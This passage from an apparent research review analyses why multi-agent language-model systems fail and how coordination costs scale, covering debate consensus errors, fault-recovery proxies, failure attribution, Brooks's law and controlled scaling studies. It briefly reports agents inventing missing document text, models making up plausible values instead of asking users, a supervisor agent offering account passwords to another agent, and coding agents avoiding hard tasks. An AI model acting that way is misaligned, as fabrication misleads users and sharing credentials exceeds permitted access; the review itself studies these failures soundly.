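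The second round seems to be the critical one. Most individual reasoning errors appeared in the first round, before the agents had read each other's answers. After they read them, errors of reasoning and evidence became less common and errors of consensus more common, and in later rounds the agents mostly failed to undo what they had agreed on. Pitre and colleagues therefore recommend checking the evidence and recording disagreements before the group settles on an answer.

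Pitre and colleagues also tested whether software could give a warning during a debate. Their detector, trained on 304 debates, predicts whether the next round will bring a premature consensus or a failed recovery. It takes little compute because it uses only changes in the agents' answers, whether they disagree and their stated confidence, not the text of their messages. They report very high recall, meaning that the detector caught nearly all of these errors.

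High recall alone doesn't make a detector useful, because a detector that flags every debate has perfect recall. Suppose a system gives wrong answers in 10% of its debates, and a perfect detector flags every premature consensus. At the rates in the table, it would flag about 25% of debates, and only 28% of those would end with a wrong answer. Such a warning could reasonably trigger another check of the evidence, but it would be a poor reason to discard the answer.

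### Recovery from injected faults

Researchers can also cause failures on purpose and see which systems recover. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) did this in *MA-Mesh* with three kinds of fault. They shut agents down at random, scrambled or deleted parts of agents' instructions, and did the same to the messages agents sent. The hardest condition combined all three. Every system ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025.

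MA-Mesh, the system they designed, puts monitoring software called a proxy between each agent and the others. The proxy checks the agent's output against the requirements of its role before the output goes further. If the output falls short, the agent gets feedback and tries again. If the agent fails too many times or doesn't respond in time, a separate agent creates a replacement with a refined description of the role. The other agents continue with the existing plan.

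The table gives success rates on one set of tasks, writing programs with graphical interfaces. MetaGPT gives its agents fixed roles, AgentVerse and EvoMAC organise their own teams, and C+I adds agents that challenge and inspect the others' messages.

| System | No faults | Agents shut down | All three faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| MetaGPT | 70.5% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
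| C+I | 68.1% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| AgentVerse | 66.5% | 32.9% | 26.4% |
| EvoMAC | 72.8% | 48.0% | 24.4% |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 71.1% | 65.7% |

Without faults, MA-Mesh's lead over EvoMAC is within the variation between runs. Almost all of its advantage comes from recovering from faults. In the hardest condition, its proxies identified 90% of the affected agents, though this figure does not count false alarms.

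A system that can't restart a dead agent is bound to do badly in this test, so the result partly shows that restarting agents works. Engineers have long known this about ordinary software, but most of the systems in the table seem unable to restart agents. Scrambled text is also easier to notice than a fluent summary with a missing end date. MA-Mesh's recovery rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles errors that look like normal work, the kind Cemri and colleagues found in their traces.

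### Finding the step that went wrong

When no proxy catches a fault as it happens, a developer has to search the trace afterwards for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Language models are poor at finding it. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Who&When, a benchmark of failed traces in which the decisive error is known. The best earlier methods picked the right step about 15% of the time in traces of ten steps, where random guessing would succeed 10% of the time, and almost never in traces of close to a hundred steps.

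One reason is that the most visible mistakes are often harmless. For example, an agent may retrieve an incomplete document and then invent the missing part. Another agent could detect that the document is incomplete and fetch it again, but the invented text is much harder to detect. A model that reads the trace tends to identify the incomplete document as the cause of the failure.

Wang and colleagues' method has a model list the possible mistakes and link each step to the later steps that depended on it. The model adds a link only if it judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It then picks a suspected mistake and examines the steps connected to it. To test step *i*, it replaces the first *i* steps with corrected versions, leaves the rest as they were, and predicts how the run would have ended. The method improved accuracy in identifying the mistaken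 step by up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods.

The method behind that improvement uses the correct answer to the task, which a developer investigating a live failure may not have. The model also predicts how the corrected run would go instead of rerunning the agents, so a wrong prediction can rule out the step that caused the failure.

Automated labels are more reliable for naming the kinds of failure in a trace, as the agreement scores from Cemri and colleagues and from Pitre and colleagues show. A developer can reasonably use them to count failures across a thousand runs. To decide which agent to fix after one bad run, it is safer to correct the suspected step and rerun the system several times to see whether the result changes.

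### Organisation or model?

Cemri and colleagues compare multi-agent systems to human organisations, in which skilled people can still cause disasters if the organisation is badly designed. Their main evidence is that ChatDev did better when its agents were reorganised but the model stayed the same. If that result holds up, it shows that organisation matters for a given model, but it leaves open whether a better model would have kept failing in the old organisation.

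The opposing view is that many of these failures are ordinary agent weaknesses that happen to appear in multi-agent systems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found several of the same problems in agents working alone. The success rate of web agents fell from 40–50% on short versions of a task to below 10% in long sessions, where they lost track of their goal and got stuck in loops. When users left out necessary details, models tended to make up plausible values instead of asking.

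Only two of the 14 modes, withholding information from another agent and ignoring another agent's input, require a second agent by definition. Together they make up 2.75% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. The largest mode under "inter-agent misalignment" is a mismatch between an agent's own reasoning and its action. On a later page about the taxonomy, Cemri, Pan and Stoica describe the inter-agent category as failures in how agents talk to each other "or the environment", which would include a lone agent misusing a tool. Coordination can still contribute to a failure that a lone agent might also have, as when a bad handoff leads an agent to repeat finished work, but readers can't tell from the label whether that happened.

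In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) re-examined traces with a label from this group, looking for agents that had misjudged what another agent knew or wanted. They set aside 258 of an initial 423 traces because the solver's "partner" only ran code, which by the usual definition makes the system one agent with a tool. In 242 traces from the other frameworks, including some from outside the first set, they found 39 clear cases. In one, a supervisor offered account passwords to a Spotify agent that needed an access token. The count is a minimum because each case had to yield a question with a clear answer, but it is still small for a label that suggests agents misunderstanding each other. Better models did not consistently produce fewer clear cases. Among traces from MetaGPT, GPT-4o produced 28 in 53, while the much weaker CodeLlama produced none in 86 and Claude produced 4 in 47. Ishfaq and Melo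 also tried to train a small model on the 39 cases, but the training barely changed the model, so it didn't test whether such practice helps.

Some failures result from both a weak model and the multi-agent design. *MASLab* (2025) tested AgentVerse with a small Qwen model, which had to propose a team of agents in an exact format before work could begin. Format errors accounted for 22% to 57% of AgentVerse's failures, depending on the set of questions. A stronger model would probably get the format right, and a single agent wouldn't have needed to propose a team.

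More recent work gives the organisational view some support. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents estimating probabilities failed in different ways under different arrangements. In a group where agents criticised each other's work, they dropped a correct minority view. In a chain, later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found real evidence. These are individual cases, so they illustrate the idea but don't show how often it holds.

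*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that act for different people and keep their information private. Some failures on Cemri and colleagues' list become more acute in such teams, and new ones appear that require separate owners or private information. The paper's taxonomy leaves out step repetition, lost history and conversation resets, on the grounds that these arise only when agents share a process. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the loops that Albayaydh and colleagues report in single agents.

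In Pitre and colleagues' debates, by contrast, organisation had little effect on how often groups failed. Giving agents explicit roles made no detectable difference. Groups with one agent in charge switched back and forth between answers less, but were wrong about as often. Letting the agents look things up produced the largest improvement. Debates involve little division of work, though, so these results may understate how much good organisation helps a software project.

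The best evidence on newer models comes from Sun and colleagues' measurements of the collaboration tax, because they gave weak and strong models the same tasks in the same arrangement. The loss fell as the models improved, as the opposing view predicts, but it hadn't reached zero in the strongest models. The added instructions recovered part of it without any change to the model. Cemri and colleagues are therefore right that developers can gain something by organising agents better, but their claim that better models won't suffice goes further than the evidence. Most of the models Sun and colleagues tested are about a year old, and the tasks were short puzzles for two agents, very different from the software projects in Cemri and colleagues' traces.

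## Why might coordination work grow faster than the number of agents?

Each pair of agents in Sun and colleagues' experiments had one conversation to manage. A group of ten agents contains 45 pairs, and a group of a hundred contains 4,950. These figures count the pairs that could communicate, not those that do, so they don't show that large groups must be overwhelmed by messages.

### Counting links

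In an all-to-all group of *n* agents, each agent can write to *n* − 1 others. Since *n*(*n* − 1) counts every pair twice, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. In a star, every agent except the orchestrator has a single link, for a total of *n* − 1. Agents may also need to settle something in groups of three or four. Each agent is either in or out of a given subgroup, so there are 2ⁿ possible subgroups, of which 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 have at least two members.

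| Agents | Links in a star | Pairs in an all-to-all group | Subgroups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 19 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 100 | 99 | 4,950 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Going from ten agents to twenty roughly doubles the number of links if all communication goes through one central agent, and roughly quadruples it if every pair is linked. The amount of communication also depends on what the agents need to tell each other. A pair might exchange fifty messages if they disagree about a design, or none if they have nothing to tell each other. Counting every possible subgroup would overstate the work, because no group has all of its subgroups meet.

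### Brooks's law

The argument that coordination work grows with the number of pairs of workers comes from software management. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) drew on his time helping to run IBM's OS/360 operating system project to argue that "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he admitted that he was "oversimplifying outrageously". He reasoned that some work can't be divided, so adding people doesn't speed it up. Newcomers also need training, and the effort this takes grows in proportion to their number. If every part of the job also depends on every other part, communication grows with the number of pairs, so four workers need six times as much of it as two.

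In his example, three people have four months to do a job, and the first quarter of it takes two months instead of one. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. Training takes up three person-months, and the team has to divide the remaining work again among five people. At the end of that month, the project is as late as if nobody had joined.

The point about indivisible work carries over to language model agents directly. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the most that *n* workers can speed up a job if a share *p* of it can run in parallel:

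speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If half of a job can run in parallel, five agents can finish it at most 1.67 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish it more than twice as fast. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of up to five agents on sets of twenty small programming tasks assigned in advance. Teams gained most when the tasks were independent. When sixteen of the twenty depended on one another, teams were on average only 1.13 times as fast as a single agent and used 5.83 times as many tokens.

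The work of training new team members applies only partly to agents. A developer can start another copy of an agent in seconds, and the copy can read the project's documents without taking up a colleague's time. But every copy still has to read them, and an agent that restarts with an empty history has to read them again.

Pairwise communication is the least certain reason, because an agent can message the whole group as easily as one partner, and ten agents can read the same file at once. But *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that agents' messages are free text with no guaranteed format, and that their meaning can drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step. Agents may then need extra messages to check that they still agree.

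### Ten agents and one repository

Suppose ten coding agents work on one repository, the shared store of a program's code and its past versions. Even if they never message each other, they have coordination work to do, because each needs an up-to-date picture of the code. If every agent makes six changes an hour, each has to take account of 54 changes by the others, for a total of 540 an hour across the group. Doubling the number of agents to twenty raises the total to 2,280, just over four times as many.

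*CodeCRDT* (2025) reports 600 trials of agents that coordinate by watching shared code. It describes the work of watching as proportional to *N* × *U*, where *N* is the number of agents and *U* is the number of updates. If the number of updates per agent stays constant, *U* grows in proportion to *N*, so the work grows with the square of *N*. An agent can use fewer tokens by not reading every update, but it may then build on code that no longer exists.

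Agents can also edit the same file. If each of the ten picks one of 100 files at random, there is a 37% chance that at least two pick the same one. With twenty agents, the chance is 87%. Real agents don't choose at random, so clashes are rarer when the work is divided well and more common when every agent needs the same settings file. Ordinary software can merge edits to different lines, but it can't check whether the merged program makes sense. For example, one agent might change a function to return prices in cents while another writes an invoice page that expects dollars. *CodeCRDT* reports a 5–10% rate of such conflicts in meaning, even when the text merged cleanly.

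Mieczkowski and colleagues saw many such clashes when they let agents choose their own jobs. Agents wrote to the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' finished files, and started on functions before the code those functions relied on existed. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 when the researchers assigned the jobs. Teams that chose their own jobs also sent more messages, and their median speed was 0.88 times that of a lone agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with assigned jobs. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of central planning, because the researchers divided the work themselves, so no orchestrator used tokens on it.

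Each agent can keep only a limited history of messages. If each of ten agents sends the others a 300-token progress report every round, each agent receives 2,700 tokens a round, or 108,000 after forty rounds. In a group of twenty, each agent receives that much in nineteen rounds. Once the history is full, the software may cut the design decision that the reports were about.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gives some evidence of this kind of overload. When groups doubled from ten agents to twenty, most models completed more tasks in total, but nearly all became less efficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency score fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%. Agents seemed to struggle to handle requests from so many partners in time, though the test doesn't show whether a full history was the reason.

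### How messages grew in logged runs

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, logged every message in 1,902 runs of coding teams in which any agent could write to any other. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, each agent held part of a shared specification. In the other, each agent owned one or more steps in a chain of calculations. The researchers fitted the number of messages to a power of the team size:

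messages = *c* × *n*ᵇ

Doubling the team doubles the messages if the exponent *b* is 1 and quadruples them if it is 2. For teams of two to eight on the chain, *b* was 1.92. On the shared specification, it was 1.76 in one batch of runs and 2.44 in another, though both used the same model and prompts. The exponent of 1.724 that Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted to the number of turns is therefore one value among several.

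Much of the growth came from agents contacting each other for the first time. On the shared specification, pairs of agents sent about three messages in each direction in teams of two, but an average of 1.27 in teams of eight. The specification had only four parts, so some agents in the larger teams had no part to work on. These agents sent 62% of their teams' messages because they had to ask the others for everything. The exponent therefore partly reflects these surplus agents, not just the coordination needed to divide work.

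A longer chain of sixteen steps gave every agent something to do. Teams of four sent 21 messages on average, while teams of eight and teams of sixteen each sent 47. The largest teams had largely stopped writing to individuals and were broadcasting to everyone. Destefanis and Aste conclude that adding agents at this size adds no messages.

That is true only of messages sent. A broadcast in a team of sixteen has fifteen recipients. If every agent reads every broadcast, the number of messages read more than quadruples, from about 120 in teams of eight to about 520 in teams of sixteen. Total reading may therefore have grown with the square of the team size, even though each agent wrote no more than before.

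### Hierarchy, interfaces and shared boards

Brooks argues that organisation exists to reduce how much people need to communicate. A hundred agents could form a tree in which one orchestrator directs nine managers, and each manager directs ten workers. The tree has 99 links, and no agent has more than eleven.

Arranging agents in a tree reduces coordination work, but it can also lose information and cause delays. A worker's discovery must pass through three other agents to reach a worker in another branch. If each of them passes on a given detail 95% of the time, the detail arrives 86% of the time. If the orchestrator fails, the branches lose contact with each other. Brooks called the tree "a barely passable approximation" to how people on a project communicate. Fixed assignments can also leave the group waiting for its slowest member. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' tests, the typical wait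 was 2.6 seconds per round with assigned jobs and 1.4 seconds without them.

Calling an agent the coordinator doesn't create a hierarchy. When Destefanis and Aste gave one agent that title in its prompt, messages didn't concentrate on it, and teams didn't reliably succeed more often. To limit the number of links, a developer has to restrict which agents can message each other, or divide the work so that they have little reason to communicate.

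Fixed interfaces are one way to divide a program among agents. An interface is an agreement on what one part of a program passes to another, and an agent that can rely on it doesn't need to keep track of how the other parts work. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers work best when they see only their own part. Fred Brooks agreed that this was sound design, but he called relying on perfect interfaces "a recipe for disaster".

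One of Destefanis and Aste's tasks, an eight-step invoice calculation, shows why. The instructions for the tax step were to pass the tax on unrounded, and those for the last step were to round everything once at the end. Teams of two and four, in which one agent had both steps, succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, in which different agents had them, failed all ten, although they discussed rounding every time. Giving both agents the full rule would probably have prevented these failures.

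With a shared board, an agent can post something once for everyone to look up, so each agent needs only a link to the board. Boards can serve very large groups. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had shared one in July 2026. Destefanis and Aste had some teams coordinate only through shared files. In teams of eight, this cut output tokens by about 42% on the shared specification, where agents had been repeating themselves in messages. It raised output tokens by about 10% on the chain, where agents already passed their work along in files.

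However, boards fill up, so they save reading only if agents can find the parts they need and ignore the rest. Every programmer on OS/360 had a copy of the project workbook, which was about five feet thick within six months. Daily changes averaged 150 pages, and filing them took a noticeable part of the working day.

### Structured teams in practice

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had groups of one to 32 agents build eight web applications and counted the tokens, then tested a more structured design. Tokens per agent fell until the group had about eight members and then rose, so beyond that size total tokens grew faster than the number of agents.

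A group of eight can use fewer tokens per agent but more in total, so eight isn't necessarily the best size. If one agent uses 10,000 tokens to build an application and each agent in a group of eight uses 6,000, the developer pays for 48,000 tokens instead of 10,000. The counts also include tokens used for programming, so they don't measure coordination alone.

Wu and colleagues' structured design borrows Brooks's idea of organising programmers like a surgical team, with specialists around a central coordinator. Specialists write to each other directly only when their parts depend on each other, which keeps the number of links roughly proportional to the number of agents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this limits neither the number of messages nor the total cost. On five web applications, their system made fewer calls to the model than MetaGPT (10 compared with 15) and delivered more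 of the required functions (84% compared with 51%), but used four times as many tokens. Compared with Claude Code, their single-agent baseline, it delivered slightly more (86% compared with 82%) with about the same number of tokens, but took a third longer. They don't report how the system's cost changes as it grows, so it is untested whether cost also stays roughly proportional to the number of agents.

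*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes much larger groups of agents run by the coding company Cursor. The agents began as equals that claimed tasks in a shared file, and each had to lock the file before changing it so that no two took the same task. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them got through only as much work as two or three. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so we would expect this result if each agent needed it for a third to a half of the time it spent on a task.

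Cursor replaced the locks with a check that rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked better, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe edits. The company then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which carry them out without consulting each other. Hundreds of workers could then edit the same code, and Lin reports "minimal conflicts". In an experiment that Fortune (2026) covered in January, the agents spent close to a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. An extra agent that checked and combined everyone's work became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it. This is Cursor's account of its own system, and it includes no conflict rate or comparison with a smaller group, but it shows that hundreds of agents can work on one project without talking to each other much.

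Whether coordination work grows faster than the number of agents depends on whether each agent has to keep up with more of the others as the group grows. When a group grows from ten agents to a hundred, the coordination work grows about tenfold if each agent still follows only five others, but 110-fold if each has to follow all the others. Cursor's workers could ignore each other because the planners had divided the job well enough, but some jobs don't divide that way.

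## What happens to cost and accuracy when agents are added in controlled tests?

Cursor's account of its coding agents includes no comparison with a single agent given the same job and budget. Kim and colleagues made that comparison across 260 combinations of model, task and topology. Adding agents raised the success rate by 80.8% on one kind of task, cut it by 70.0% on another, and on average made almost no difference. The study's often-quoted figure of a 17.2-fold amplification of errors means much less than it appears to.

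### The experiment

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid groups of three or four agents. They used three models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the strongest. The version that Google publicised in January 2026 covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and the latest version adds 80 on two programming benchmarks. In the later journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) make more modest claims about some of the results.

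Every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts. The researchers also tried to equalise computing budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but they probably did not fully succeed. The single agent could take up to ten steps, while three debating agents could take up to nine each (27 in total) and three sub-agents under an orchestrator could take up to 15 each (45 in total).

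Their efficiency figures also cast doubt on whether the token budgets were really matched. The single agent achieved five times as many successes per thousand tokens as the hybrid group, although their success rates were nearly equal. The hybrid group must therefore have used almost five times as many tokens per task, perhaps because the matched budget left out the tokens that agents use to read each other's messages. If the groups did have more tokens to use, their losses look worse and their gains less impressive.

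### From +80.8% to −70.0%

The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent. In finance, for example, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, an increase of 28 percentage points, or 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior analyst | 50 | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
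| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 100 | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| WorkBench | Email, calendars and other office work | 100 | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 20 | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 20 | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
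| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 100 | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

An example from the logs may explain why crafting and finance came out so differently. In Minecraft, the single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised group split the same job among three agents. One researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third did any crafting, and the group used its budget on messages about a job that was too small to divide.

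In the finance example, a single agent had to assess a merger. It searched the news, then the company's official filings, and spent its remaining turns following one lead after another without researching the merger broadly enough. In the centralised group, one agent covered news and regulation, another covered the filings, and a third covered the effect on operations. None of them had to wait for another's results, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

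However, coordination accounts for only part of the gain in finance. The independent groups, whose agents never exchanged a message, still improved on the single agent by 57%, which was most of the gain. That improvement could have come from searching more widely or from having more steps. Testing a single agent with 45 steps would help to separate these explanations.

Predicting which tasks will divide well is also hard. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score from 0 to 1 and estimated that groups start to do worse at about 0.40. Finance, which had the largest gain, scored 0.407, and crafting, which had the largest loss, scored 0.419, so both were just above that threshold. The researchers also adjusted the scores to fit the results they had observed, so agreement between the scores and the results is weak evidence. They conclude that what matters is whether a task's steps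 depend on one another, which is plausible, but they reached this conclusion after seeing the results.

The average change over all the benchmarks and topologies was −0.3%, with a standard deviation of 37.5%. This average depends almost entirely on which benchmarks the researchers chose, and would be about −15% without finance. A developer can learn little from it about a particular task, except that adding agents is not a safe default.

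### Turns and overhead

Adding agents reliably added turns, whether or not it improved the results. A turn is one round of reasoning and response by one agent. Coordination overhead here is the number of extra turns a group took, as a percentage of the single agent's 7.2:

overhead = (group's turns − single agent's turns) / single agent's turns × 100%

| | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
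|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |

If a hybrid group and a single agent each had 4,800 tokens for a task, the single agent could use about 670 per turn and the group about 110. One way extra agents can make a system worse is by leaving each agent fewer tokens to reason with per turn.

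Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns *T* for a group of *n* agents:

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

The curve gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, and it closely matches the averages it was fitted to (*R*² = 0.974). They infer from it that groups on a fixed budget hit a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents.

The curve can't support that conclusion. The groups in the main experiment had at most four agents, so the figures for six and ten are extrapolations. The curve was also fitted to averages over different topologies. For three agents, the curve predicts about 24 turns, but the independent groups took 11.4 and the decentralised groups 26.1. Changing who talks to whom therefore more than doubled the number of turns without adding an agent. If ten independent agents each took as many turns as those three did, they would need 38 turns in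 total, compared with the 157 that the curve predicts.

Much of the turn count also comes from the experiment's settings. The limits on rounds and steps allowed a decentralised group 27 turns, and it took 26.1 on average. Kim and colleagues describe the number of model calls in a decentralised group as proportional to *d* × *n* × *k*, where *d* is the number of debate rounds, *n* is the number of agents and *k* is the maximum number of steps per agent. If rounds and steps are fixed, doubling the number of agents doubles the number of calls. For turns to grow with a power of 1.724, larger groups would have to hold more rounds or use more steps, and a developer can limit both.

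A separate test varied the number of agents from one to nine, using two Google models. Groups using the weaker model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved up to seven agents and then got worse. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised groups reached their best score with fewer agents, and centralised groups gained little beyond five. Both patterns fit the idea that the drawbacks of extra agents eventually outweigh the benefits, but a peak at seven doesn't fit a hard limit of three or four.

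### The 17.2-fold error amplification

The single agent failed 53.4% of its tasks, so independent agents could have failed at most 1.87 times as many (1/0.534). The 17.2-fold amplification therefore can't be a ratio of task failure rates. It is also far above the limit of *n* times that Banu derived for *n* independent agents, which would be three in this experiment.

The ratio of failed tasks is easy to work out from the success rates. The independent groups failed 63.0% of their tasks, so their ratio is 0.630/0.534, or about 1.18:

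| | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-level error amplification | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Failed tasks compared with a single agent | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues put the task-level ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, but by these success rates, only the independent groups fall within that range. The other groups failed about as often as the single agent did.

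The ratio of 1.18 for independent groups is an average over very different results. These groups failed 0.69 times as many tasks as the single agent in finance and 1.92 times as many in crafting. The success rates also appear to come from the four original benchmarks alone, since the single agent's 46.6% is exactly its average on those four. Including the two programming benchmarks would lower the ratio to about 1.14.

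The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures between agents caused. Independent agents never communicate, so it is hard to see how they could score highest on it. When the researchers sorted errors by type, they found no coordination failures in the independent groups, 1.8% in the centralised groups and 12.4% in the hybrid groups.

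Checking other agents' work appears to reduce errors. Groups in which agents did this, either through an orchestrator or in debate, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than the single agent, while independent groups made 4.6% more. The centralised groups were also much less likely to forget something they had already established. The centralised figure of 4.4 therefore does not mean that a centralised group makes four times as many mistakes as one agent.

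The trace-level measure also did little to explain which systems succeeded. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 configurations and found no significant effect of error amplification, either by itself (*p* = 0.66) or in combination with the number of tools (*p* = 0.33). They conclude that differences in efficiency and overhead explain the results better. The regression is weak evidence for this, because each topology has just one value of each measure, which the researchers applied to every benchmark. With only five topologies to compare, the regression can hardly separate the effect of amplified errors from the effect of extra turns. Error amplification did have a significant effect in combination with the single agent's success rate, and the journal version presents this as a second finding after the 45% threshold.

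### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule for deciding when to add agents. If a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks, more agents are unlikely to help, an effect they call capability saturation. A group can improve on an agent that solves 90% of its tasks by at most ten percentage points, and coordination still adds to the cost of running the group.

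The threshold comes from two coefficients in the regression. Let *P* be the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The estimated effect of adding agents is then proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

This is positive when *P* is low, negative when it is high, and zero when *P* is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert 0.17 standard deviations to a success rate of about 45%. The 0.040 coefficient is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Based on that uncertainty alone, the crossing point could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

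The researchers checked their regression in two ways. The first check accounts for the 260 configurations sharing six benchmarks, which means that an oddity in one benchmark affects 40 or more configurations at once. The second accounts for the 19 effects they tested, about one of which would look significant by chance. An effect passes a check if its *p*-value stays below 0.05.

| Effect | Original *p* | Allowing for shared benchmarks | Allowing for 19 tests |
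|---|---|---|---|
| Systems do better on tasks where a single agent does better | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Adding agents helps less where a single agent does better | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Error amplification matters more where a single agent does better | 0.022 | 0.030 | above 0.05 |
| The effect of efficiency changes with the number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 | 0.026 |
| Systems do better on tasks with more tools | below 0.001 | 0.172 | below 0.001 |

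Only the first effect passes both checks. The paper presents it as confirmation of capability saturation, but it shows only that all systems do better on easier tasks. The second effect, which produces the threshold, passes neither check. The threshold may still be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

The fourth effect has a negative coefficient, which would ordinarily mean that efficiency matters less when a task involves more tools. Kim and colleagues instead take it to mean that coordination is a greater burden on groups when there are many tools. The results fit the ordinary reading better. On WorkBench, which has 16 tools, the decentralised groups slightly outperformed the single agent, while on Terminal-Bench, which has two, three of the four kinds of group did worse than the single agent.

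The best support for the threshold comes from the two programming benchmarks. Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of cases, which would be 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The published scores give about that number if the single agent is compared with the best of the four groups and a tie counts as a correct prediction. Comparing the single agent with the groups' average instead gives 13 correct predictions.

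Chance could produce some of this agreement, because each score is based on only 20 tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 45% would solve at least 12 of 20 about 13% of the time. A group with the same ability would then probably score lower, and adding agents would seem to have hurt a strong model. If the single agent instead scored low by chance, adding agents would seem to have helped a weak model.

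The full regression accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations the researchers held back from the fitting. A much simpler version, with only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounts for 36%. The full version correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the held-back configurations, compared with 20% for random choice.

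The predictions were less accurate for new models. The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus. The predictions favoured the hybrid group for all three, but a centralised or decentralised group did better each time. The single agents succeeded on 45%, 36% and 34% of the tasks respectively, and the best groups on 48%, 50% and 48%. These gains are consistent with the 45% threshold, since no single agent started above it. They also show that a group can still help a newer model if the task is hard enough.

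Kim and colleagues now describe the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", which seems right. A developer can cheaply measure a single agent's success rate, and a high rate is a good reason to hesitate before adding agents, but the threshold is not precise enough to justify treating 44% and 46% differently.

Another limit of the study is that Kim and colleagues used the same prompts for every model. This makes the comparison fair but may hide what a group could achieve with instructions written for it. Sun and colleagues recovered part of their collaboration tax by adding four clauses to the prompt. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that groups that rely on elaborate prompts are unlikely to last, because developers will train agents to cooperate. Kim and colleagues don't describe any such training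 for their agents, and newer models have replaced all nine used in the main experiment, so the results are a better guide to the overall pattern than to how current models perform.

### Comparisons at equal budgets

A group of agents usually uses more tokens than a single agent, and a single agent might also do better with more tokens. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tried to remove this difference by fixing the number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The count excludes prompts and final answers. Their multi-hop questions require linking several facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born.

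They tested four models from three families and gave the single agent the whole thinking budget in one call. Five kinds of group had to divide the same budget:

- In the *sequential* design, a planner splits the question into steps, and each worker passes its result to the next.
- In the *subtask-parallel* design, workers solve separate parts at the same time.
- In the *parallel-roles* design, two agents try to answer the question, a third lists the relevant facts and a fourth looks for pitfalls.
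- In the *debate* design, two agents answer and then criticise each other.
- In the *ensemble* design, several agents answer independently and a judge picks one of the answers.

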